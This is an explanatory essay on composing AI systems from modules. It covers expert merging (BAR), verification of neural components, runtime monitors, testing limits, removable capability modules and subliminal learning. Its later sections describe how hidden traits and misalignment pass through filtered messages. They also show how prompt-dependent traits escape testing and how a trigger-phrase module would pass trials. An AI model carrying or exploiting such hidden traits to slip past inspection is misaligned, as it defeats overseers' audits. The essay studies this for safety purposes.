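Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through further stages known as post-training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the anchor method to these stages. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished assistant with 7 billion parameters:

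1. **Train each expert separately, next to a frozen anchor.** The mathematics and code experts go through mid-training (more pretraining, on text from their domain), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts get only the fine-tuning.
2. **Merge them.** All the experts go into one model. Where the layers they share have drifted apart, BAR averages them.
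3. **Train the router.** Everything else stays frozen, and the router learns from 5% of the fine-tuning data, drawn from every domain.

A tool-use expert trained with all the shared layers frozen throughout, as in FlexOlmo, scored 20.3 instead of 46.4 because it could not learn the new tokens used to call tools. Morrison and colleagues therefore unfroze the input and output layers during fine-tuning and all the shared layers during reinforcement learning.

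The overall score in this table averages seven categories, four of which are omitted here:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Safety expert with the anchor | 35.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 94.6 |
| BAR, all experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 93.9 |
| Full retraining, including mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |
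| Weight averaging, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
| Weight averaging after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |

BAR came close to full retraining overall, though it was well behind on code. Its safety score fell only slightly after assembly, from 94.6 to 94.0. This score averages five benchmarks, which test whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Individual results changed more than the average, with one benchmark of harmful requests falling from 92.8 to 90.0 and another rising from 94.5 to 96.0.

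These scores come from running all five experts on every token, so the router only set how much weight each one got. When Morrison and colleagues trained and ran the router with one expert per token, the safety score was 86.5 and the mathematics score was 12.2. With four experts, the results were almost as good as with five.

Next, they added the experts one at a time, retraining only the router. The overall score rose from 31.3 to 38.9 after they added mathematics, 42.3 after code, 46.5 after tool use and 49.1 after safety. They conclude that new experts don't degrade existing skills. The mathematics average supports this, falling only from 57.9 to 56.2, but a gain on easier school problems mostly offset a drop from 40.0 to 31.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The chat score also fell, from 48.9 in the original assistant to 38.7. Assembly probably isn't the main cause of that decline,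 because the separate experts had already fallen to between 38 and 43.

Replacing an expert also worked well. A newer code expert raised the assembled model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and a mathematics expert with added reinforcement learning raised the model's mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. No other category moved by more than 2 points in either case. However, reinforcement learning changes the attention layers, and BAR averages those layers across the experts, so upgrading one expert may change the attention layers used with experts that were not retrained.

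### Why weight averaging needs models that stayed close

Weight averaging is the simplest form of model merging. Crisostomi explains that developers often fine-tune one base model several times with different settings, and that averaging the resulting models can work better than keeping only the best one. Averaging can also work very badly, as with BAR's score of 6.5.

A network with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x. Network A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, while network B has w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.5. Both compute 2x, but their averaged weights are 2.5 and 1.25, which compute about 3.1x. If B's weights had stayed close to A's, at 1.1 and 1.82, the average would have computed almost exactly 2x. In general, if θ is the common starting point and δ is a small change in the weights, then

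f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Jδ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives at θ. The effects of small changes simply add up, so averaging the weights gives roughly the average of the outputs. For large changes this approximation fails. If the models never had a common start, their neurons may also be in different orders.

Models trained from the same starting point can still fail to merge if training moves them too far apart. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) states that training two models with very different learning rates (the size of each training step) can leave a high loss barrier between them. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025), merging failed when the learning rate was too large.

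Morrison and colleagues blame the collapse to 6.5 on how far the models had diverged during mid-training. The learning rate is consistent with this, since it was nine times as high in mid-training as in fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning it was more than a hundred times lower than in fine-tuning, which may be why BAR could average the attention layers afterwards without much harm. But long separate training does not always ruin an average, since averaging FlexOlmo's models, each trained on 50 billion tokens of its own, still gave a slightly better model than the public one.

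How well models merge depends on more than distance. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that they merge better when their fine-tuning examples cover things the base model had already learned well.

### How independent are these experts?

| | Branch-Train-MiX | FlexOlmo | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common start | Llama-2 7B | One public model | One base model |
| Frozen while the experts train | Nothing | Anchor and all shared layers | Anchor, and shared layers during mid-training |
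| Shared layers at assembly | Averaged | Already identical | Averaged where they differ |
| Training after assembly | Whole model, on data from all domains | None, or the router on public data | Router, on data from all domains |

FlexOlmo without router tuning is the strongest example of independent training. Its experts trained on separate data, their owners needed only the public model, and nobody adjusted any weights after assembly. A common frozen part made it unnecessary to fit each pair of modules together, as the shared auxiliary module did for Gygli and colleagues. BAR's experts are less independent because its router trains on examples from every domain with all the experts present, and Branch-Train-MiX's experts are less independent still.

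In all three systems, the experts began as copies of the same network. None of these experiments inserted an expert from a different base model. Doing so would probably fail without conversion, judging by how ordinary networks behave when their halves are swapped. Starting from the same network also ties the experts to one version of the base model, so in BAR, upgrading the anchor means retraining every expert.

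The benchmarks also require little cooperation between experts, since most questions need only one kind of knowledge. This may explain why the digit skills worked alone but failed in combination, while other modules of the same kind could be combined. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), researchers separately trained four such modules, for instruction following, science, code and mathematics, and added them to one model in turn. The average score rose at every step, from 50.4 to 67.8. The digit tasks required one skill to work on the result of another, whereas a science question rarely needs the code module.

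None of the three mixture-of-experts systems has an interface specification. An expert adds its output to the residual stream, where every later layer can read it, and training rewards only correct predictions. The anchor helps the experts work together, but it doesn't limit what they can pass to later layers.

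## Proving a system safe from properties of its parts

A benchmark score for an assembled model such as BAR covers only the questions in the benchmark. A proof could cover every permitted input, but proofs about a whole large network are mostly infeasible. Engineers therefore try to prove properties of each part and combine the results, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning.

Let P be the property that the whole system must have, for example that an aircraft stays on the taxiway. Let A be some condition on the signal at the interface. If the sender always guarantees A, and the receiver ensures P whenever A holds, then the joined system ensures P. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write this as

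⟨true, sender, A⟩ and ⟨A, receiver, P⟩ together imply ⟨true, sender ∥ receiver, P⟩.

Here ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system containing M that satisfies A also satisfies P, "true" stands for no assumption, and ∥ means the two modules run together. Bagheri's theorem about conforming senders and receivers has this form, where A is the condition that the signal is valid for the correct state. A developer who replaces the sender only has to prove A for the new sender.

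### When modules feed back into each other

The rule covers a one-way chain, but it doesn't cover two modules that feed each other. For example, each module might guarantee an output of at most 1 as long as the other's output is at most 1. If both outputs start at 5, neither module breaks its guarantee, because neither assumption ever held. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) calls this the circularity problem.

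The usual solution is induction over time. Both guarantees must hold at the start, and each module must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption has held. Neither module can then be the first to fail. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) proved results of this kind for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. In a chain, each module only has to meet its guarantee while its assumption holds, but a loop needs a stronger condition.

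### Adding up errors

A can also be a limit on error. Suppose a sender's signal is never more than 0.05 away from the correct one, and the receiver magnifies any difference in its input by a factor of at most 20. The output is then off by at most 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. If the system can tolerate an error of 1.5, this proves it safe.

The factor of 20 is a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. For a longer chain, Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proved the general formula in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If module i adds an error of at most εᵢ and has Lipschitz bound Lᵢ, the total error is at most

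Σᵢ εᵢ · (the product of Lⱼ over all later modules j).

The table shows this bound when every module adds up to 0.05 and all have the same L:

| Modules in the chain | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 421 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 12.75 | 67 million |
| 24 | 1.20 | 839,000 | 4 × 10²⁸ |

Many language models have 24 layers or more. The bound assumes that at every step the error points in exactly the direction that the next module magnifies most. This hardly ever happens, so the true error may be tiny even when the bound is huge.

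Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured the trade-off between a transformer's Lipschitz bound and its accuracy. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs, so they modified it and limited the size of the weights throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Yet the largest activation in that model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, far below the worst case the bound allows. They had better results with a small image classifier, lowering its bound from 7,619 to 15.2 with no loss of accuracy. Other methods calculate tighter bounds, but finding the smallest valid bound is computationally hard.

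Andric applied the formula to language models by replacing each block with a copy in a simple, checkable format. The copies had the same weights, so they differed from the originals only in numerical details. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the internal vectors still drifted by up to about 2.1, while perplexity changed by only 0.00006. The theorem requires each error limit to hold for every input. Andric measured the errors on a finite set of prompts and assumed the Lipschitz property, so the result is evidence about those prompts, as Andric states.

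In a loop, an error passes through the same parts repeatedly. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* gives the usual condition, that a full trip around the loop must shrink differences. For example, if each trip multiplies an error by 0.8 and adds 0.05, the total never exceeds 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25. If each trip multiplies the error by 1.1, the bound grows without limit.

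### An aircraft that steers by camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided error bounds in their study of an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

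Nobody knows how to model every image the camera might take, so the researchers left the camera and network out and derived what the rest of the system needs from them:

1. Divide position and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates.
2. Build a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong.
3. Find every sequence of estimates that could take the aircraft into an unsafe state.
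4. Forbid those sequences and allow all others.

The result is the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the estimates that still guarantees safety. It was much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft, with seven states compared to the model's 99. With 303 possible estimates, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

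The assumption allows many wrong estimates. If the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, the network can report that it is left of centre and pointing right, because the controller goes straight in both cases. But if the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing right, only three of the nine estimates are safe. The researchers propose using such conditions to test and train networks, because the conditions are less strict than requiring a correct estimate every time.

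The remaining step is to show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible, so they check the assumption at run time. A monitor tracks which of the assumption's seven states is current and aborts at the first estimate not allowed in that state. The monitor does not need the aircraft's true position, but an assumption that refers only to estimates has to be stricter than one that can also refer to the true position.

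They measured the network's errors on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would interrupt. In their error model, the network recognised a centred aircraft 96.2% of the time, but classified an aircraft on the left as centred 68.1% of the time. The probability of an abort approached 1 for both versions of the network they tried as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. The guarantee is therefore that the aircraft is safe or has aborted, provided the model of its motion is right and aborting is itself safe.

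Error rates also depend on conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) models TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark images to study how lighting and changes in lighting affect safety.

### Proofs that include the network

When a network is small and its inputs and outputs have plain meanings, it can be part of the proof. An early example is Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, who verified a simulated racing car that steers by 1,081 laser distance readings. They divided tracks into five types of segment (straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right) and trained a small network for each. Every segment has an entry region and an exit region, defined by the car's position, speed and angle. They then proved two things:

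- From anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
- Every exit region leads safely into the entry region of any segment that may come next.

Together these cover any track made of the five segments, however long. Earlier methods followed the car step by step through a whole track, so their approximation errors accumulated. Here the proof starts over at each segment, assuming only that the car is somewhere in the entry region. Another network identifies the current segment, and the proof doesn't assume that this network is always right.

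Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the proof more cleanly. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the physical world, and Φ the safety property. They look for a condition ψ such that

ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

A specialised solver checks ψ(N), the claim about this network, for every permitted input. A person proves the rest in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. That proof covers every f that satisfies ψ, so it still holds if the network is replaced by another that satisfies ψ. The Vehicle language lets developers write ψ once and use it for training, for the solver and in any of four theorem provers.

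Their running example is a car in a crosswind on a road that extends 3 units either side of the centre. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. From the current reading s and the previous reading s′, the network computes a change in sideways velocity, c. The condition ψ is

|c + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the old position and velocity. The car's next position is the sum of four things: the network's deviation from s′ − 2s (below 1.25), twice the current sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25) and the change in the wind (at most 1). The total is below 3, so the car stays on the road. Its next reading is therefore within 3.25, which satisfies ψ's assumption for the following step. Because the system is a loop, the proof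 uses induction to extend this result to all future steps. Errors don't accumulate because each step depends only on the most recent ones.

The larger case study is a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and calculates a dose from five numbers (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight). ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak concentration added by the new dose stay within the safe limit. This is enough to keep the total within the limit because the device waits between doses until the concentration is falling, so the contribution from earlier doses can only shrink. The proof is about 1,200 lines long.

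The guarantee depends on assumptions that the theorem prover doesn't check. The prover accepts ψ(N) as an axiom, so one has to trust Vehicle and the solver. The equations must also describe the patient, and they treat the body as a single volume of blood.

### Nobody can write A for an activation vector

All these proofs treat the network as a closed box whose outputs are metres, steering commands or doses. Daggitt and colleagues say they know of no practical case that requires reasoning about the inside of the network. They suggest that a network whose internal structure matters could be divided into parts with explicit specifications. But the specification for a join in the middle of a general model would have to describe a vector of thousands of activations.

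To be useful, the condition A must be weak enough to prove of the sender but strong enough for the receiver to ensure P. "Every number lies between −1,000 and 1,000" is easy to check, but it allows many vectors on which the receiver might violate P. "The vector represents a pedestrian ahead" might be strong enough, but nobody can translate it into a condition on 4,096 numbers. A trained probe could replace the definition, but the proof would then be about what the probe detects. Bagheri's receivers depended on parts of the signal that the public decoder ignored, so two vectors with the same reading may affect a receiver differently.

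The method that derived A automatically for TaxiNet doesn't help directly, because it works through the possible outputs. Even if each of 4,096 activations could take only two values, there would be about 10¹²³³ combinations. When there are too many outputs, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping those that lead to the same decision, but a general model has no simple controller to determine the groups.

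*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) notes that it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car, and that formal methods don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to fall back on testing. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

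### Narrow the interface, or monitor it

The best reply is to stop trying to specify the whole vector. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note that safety requirements concern objects and distances rather than latent features. They recommend that large models pass on explicit descriptions with units, a time and a measure of uncertainty, and be able to answer "unknown". People can then write A in ordinary terms and prove properties of the planner that receives these descriptions.

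A narrow interface makes the receiver's half of the proof feasible, but no proof yet covers the sender's half, which is that a pedestrian is present wherever the model reports one. The interface also discards any information its vocabulary can't express.

Engineers can monitor whether the vector stays where it has to. To define a condition, Kapoor and colleagues run reference images through an encoder and require the current vector to lie within a set distance of one of the resulting vectors. In one case, a robot's gripper was supposed to stay empty. The limit was 0.409, and the distances to the reference vectors at four successive moments were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raised an alarm at the fourth, when the gripper had taken hold of an object. They set such limits from sample data, using a method whose guarantee is statistical and holds only if new situations resemble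 the samples. They also acknowledge that the distance between vectors may not reflect the differences that matter.

Monitors for language-model agents can check actions instead of activations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks an agent's observed behaviour against a written contract. Under the contract, an event such as a refund request creates an obligation that the agent must meet later in the session.

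A monitor can enforce P only if the system has something safe to do when A fails. Zheng and colleagues propose switching to a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance. That is realistic for a vehicle that can brake, but a general-purpose language model has no obvious equivalent apart from refusing to answer or handing the task to a person.

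## Whether composability can serve as a safety test

Nobody can yet write the interface condition that a proof would need for a large general model, so a developer who replaces a module has to rely on tests. The obvious test is to join the new module to the old ones and measure how well the whole system works. How much evidence of safety a good result provides depends on what the developer is claiming.

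### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose a company has 20 interchangeable senders and 20 interchangeable receivers, which can form 400 systems. It might make any of these claims (the thresholds are only examples):

1. **Performance survives replacement.** In each of the 400 systems, accuracy on a fixed set of tasks is at most 2 percentage points below the receiver's accuracy with its original sender.
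2. **A stated safety behaviour survives replacement.** Each of the 400 systems complies with at most 1% of requests of certain listed dangerous kinds.
3. **Separate audits are enough.** Auditors examine each module without its partners and pass or reject it. Every system built from two modules that passed complies with at most 1% of those dangerous requests.

Each claim has to hold for the worst pair, so a single bad pair refutes it. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a new sender might drop the part of the signal that marks a request as dangerous without changing accuracy on ordinary tasks.

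The third claim would save the most work, because 40 audits would replace 400 joint tests. But to be useful for later replacements, it has to hold for modules that nobody has built yet, and testing the present 400 systems can't establish that. The company would also have to report how many modules pass, since an audit that rejected every module would satisfy the claim trivially.

### What 300 clean trials establish

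If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is about 0.049. So after 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million such trials.

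The result of a composability test applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials. A module that misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular phrase will pass any number of trials without that phrase, much like the stitched networks that relied on background colour.

Averaging over pairs can also hide a pair that always fails. If 399 of the 400 systems never fail and one always does, the average failure rate is 0.25%, well within a 1% threshold, but anyone who installs the faulty system gets a failure every time. Spot checks can miss it too. If each of 300 trials uses a randomly chosen pair, the chance of never testing the faulty one is about 47%.

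Testing every pair separately avoids this but takes far more trials. To be 95% confident that all 400 failure rates are below 1%, each pair needs 895 trials without a failure, using a simple correction for making 400 comparisons. That is 358,000 trials in total. Even then, the 400 systems contain only 20 different senders. If those were a random sample of the senders that developers will ever build, 20 good ones would show only that fewer than about 14% are bad.

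### Bounded services and readable interfaces

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for building advanced AI out of limited services instead of one general agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count as a service, even though it needs a detailed understanding of the world.

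Drexler accepts that deep-learning systems may remain opaque inside, but argues that restricting the information and resources at a module's boundary limits what it can do. If so, auditors could learn a lot about a module without examining its internals, by checking what it receives, what it may return, how long it runs and what it keeps afterwards.

He also concedes that such measures reduce the problem of controlling AI without solving it, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need further study. This leaves the third claim open, because each service could stay within its bounds while the combination did something none of them does alone.

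Auditors would also need to read the messages between modules. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues for prioritizing these messages because learning one format would make many of them readable at once. But the essay predicts that some modules will develop their own formats. In Marincat's experiment, even groups built on the same base model did so.

### Capabilities that leave with their module

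The best experimental support for the optimists comes from training a capability into a part of the network that developers can delete. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a set of corrections to weights throughout the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) restricted the corrections from chosen examples to a chosen region, so that only this region could learn from them.

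They first tried it on an autoencoder that compresses handwritten digits into 32 numbers. The digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the last 16. To check for leakage, they trained a separate decoder on the last 16 alone. It reproduced 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant.

Labels for dangerous material are never complete, so it matters what happens to unlabelled examples. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's residual stream, related words such as "Oregon" and "Texas" also became associated with that dimension, an effect they call absorption.

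Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a variant of the method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology, and set those weights to zero after training. When they then tried to teach the model biology again, it took 350 steps to recover, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. A model that had "unlearned" biology after ordinary training recovered in 50 steps.

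They also measured leakage in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. The rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% of the total. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer outputs

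y = E₁(x) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(x),

where E₁ is a core network that is always on, the other Eᵢ are small modules for restricted subjects, and each mᵢ is a switch set to 1 or 0. Unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, the operator sets the switches. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and training worked as follows:

- On text about a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module both process the text. The module always learns from it, while the core learns from it only half the time.
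- On ordinary text, the core always learns. A fifth of the time, a randomly chosen module is on as well, so the core gets used to working with or without it.

Switching off a module left the model about as weak in that subject as a model trained without data on it. When half the training text had no labels, switching off modules removed more of the restricted ability than filtering did. The model with modules switched off was as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. Some of that remaining ability is general language skill, which neither method tries to remove. The modules also worked well together, although training had never used all of them at once.

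This is good evidence that developers can build in a removable part and test the effect of removing it. It doesn't extend to modules from different developers, because everything came from one training run. Roland and colleagues measured prediction error instead of success at dangerous tasks, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They add that some harmful abilities may overlap too much with useful ones to separate. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

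### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Critics object that understanding and safety don't carry over from parts to wholes. An engineer can know how every transistor in a computer behaves and how they are all wired together, yet not know how a neural network running on that computer reaches its answers. A single logic gate has no goals and does nothing suspicious, so checking the gates one at a time would not expose a malicious program. The same may be true of larger parts. An organisation can do harm that none of its well-meaning members intended or noticed, because none of them sees the whole.

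The critics make one exception for highly capable, well-intentioned parts, which might predict their joint effects and prevent harm. This exception does little to help an auditor who chose small, limited parts because they were easier to check.

Defenders of decomposition reply that engineers can choose arrangements of parts that are understandable as a whole, as they do in large software projects. They never expected every arrangement of understandable parts to be understandable. Both sides agree that a few parts with simple interfaces are easier to reason about than thousands, but they disagree about whether anyone can keep the interactions simple when the parts are neural networks.

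*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses a case where correcting the output of one part of a system made the final result worse. An image-captioning system had three learned parts: a detector that lists objects, a language model that writes candidate sentences about them, and a ranker that picks one. Given a photograph of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the detector wrongly reported a computer, and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Researchers then corrected the detector's list by hand. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, though the photograph contained no person. The language model probably assigned a higher probability to a person wearing glasses than to a bear wearing them.

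Kästner and colleagues blame the lack of specifications. Without an exact account of which sentences are correct for a given list of objects, nobody can say which part failed. But parts with clear jobs can also interfere with each other. In a small counterexample to the third claim, one blogging plugin replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. Each plugin passes its own tests, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather code.

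They argue that dividing a system into parts usually works, even when the division is imperfect, if developers test the assembled system, isolate the parts from one another and decide in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, if a car's cruise control, emergency brake and map give different speeds, the car can use the lowest. Such rules depend on knowing which choice is safe in a particular domain, and nobody knows an equivalent rule for a vector of 4,096 activations.

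A system can also be perfectly modular and harmful by design. Suppose one module finds flaws in software, another writes code to exploit them, and a third chooses victims. All three could meet their specifications, leak nothing and work with any replacement. The removable modules can be harmful too, since Roland and colleagues could fully restore a dangerous capability by turning its switch back on. A defender could reply that modularity at least gives the operator a switch to turn off and a channel to monitor. That helps control a system, but someone still has to check what the system is for.

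### A new perception module under an old driving policy

The driving study *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* tested the first claim in a setting where failure would be dangerous. A perception module turns camera and laser data into a representation, and a driving policy uses it to choose actions. The researchers replaced the perception module, froze the policy and drove a simulated car through a right turn into dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the lane. The score was 98.6 with the original module.

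| Change to the perception module | No conversion | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching | Policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Different sensor arrangement | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Trained on real streets, tested in the simulator | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 | 35.1 |

A convolutional stitching layer, trained on labelled data from the simulator, recovered most of the lost performance. After the sensors changed, fitting this layer took under an hour, compared with 22 hours for retraining the policy. In the last row, the layer probably also adapted the perception module to the simulator, since retraining the policy barely helped.

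If we apply the example threshold of 2 points to the driving score, convolutional stitching passes only with the different seed. The results support the second claim even less. After the change of sensors, the stitched car completed 97.1% of the route, compared with 100% originally. Penalties account for the gap between completion and driving score, which grew from 1.4 to 5.9 points, so the stitched car also drove less safely or less lawfully. The study reports only the combined score, so we can't tell whether the extra penalties were for collisions or something milder. It also tested only one type of traffic situation.

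### Safety after merging

Merging blends the weights of several models instead of joining modules, but it raises the same question of whether a safe component makes the combination safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its base model in varying proportions. As the base model's share rose, scores on a toxic-text test got worse, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a hazardous-knowledge test barely changed.

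The paper argues that any such blend is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. The measurements on those two tests fit this claim fairly well. As a general rule, though, it depends on a mixture never being worse than its worst ingredient, and the captioning system is a reason to doubt that. The argument also isn't reassuring when a company keeps its base model private.

Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Developers can make a model less toxic by subtracting the weight changes of another model trained to be toxic, though they first have to train the toxic model. In BAR, the mixture-of-experts assistant, the average safety score barely changed after assembly, but the score on one of its five benchmarks fell by almost 3 points. These results support the second claim only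 for particular models and tests, and none of them supports the third.

### Traits that pass between related models

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's number sequences, is a problem for the third claim because the trait passes through messages that an inspector would approve. In the original experiments (Cloud et al., 2025), a filter discarded any output containing anything but numbers, and the student still picked up the trait. Zhang and Xin note that misalignment can spread in the same way.

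The 2025 experiments found the effect mainly between models with the same base. The proposed explanation is that training a model to imitate another that started from the same weights also moves it towards the other's traits, even if the training task is unrelated to them. Later work found some transfer between unrelated models, but much less. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes such gaps to the model-specific part of a trait's direction in activation space.

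In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the channel is too fragile to be reliable. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its frozen weights. They found that transfer peaked at certain matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

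Fragility also makes a trait harder to detect. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that identified it as Qwen. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have seen almost no sign of the trait, however many questions they asked.

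Subliminal learning requires one model to train on another's output, so it doesn't affect frozen modules that only exchange signals. But developers often train replacement modules by imitation, and they often start from a shared base, as in BAR and FlexOlmo, so that the parts fit together. Hidden traits also pass most easily between models that share a base.
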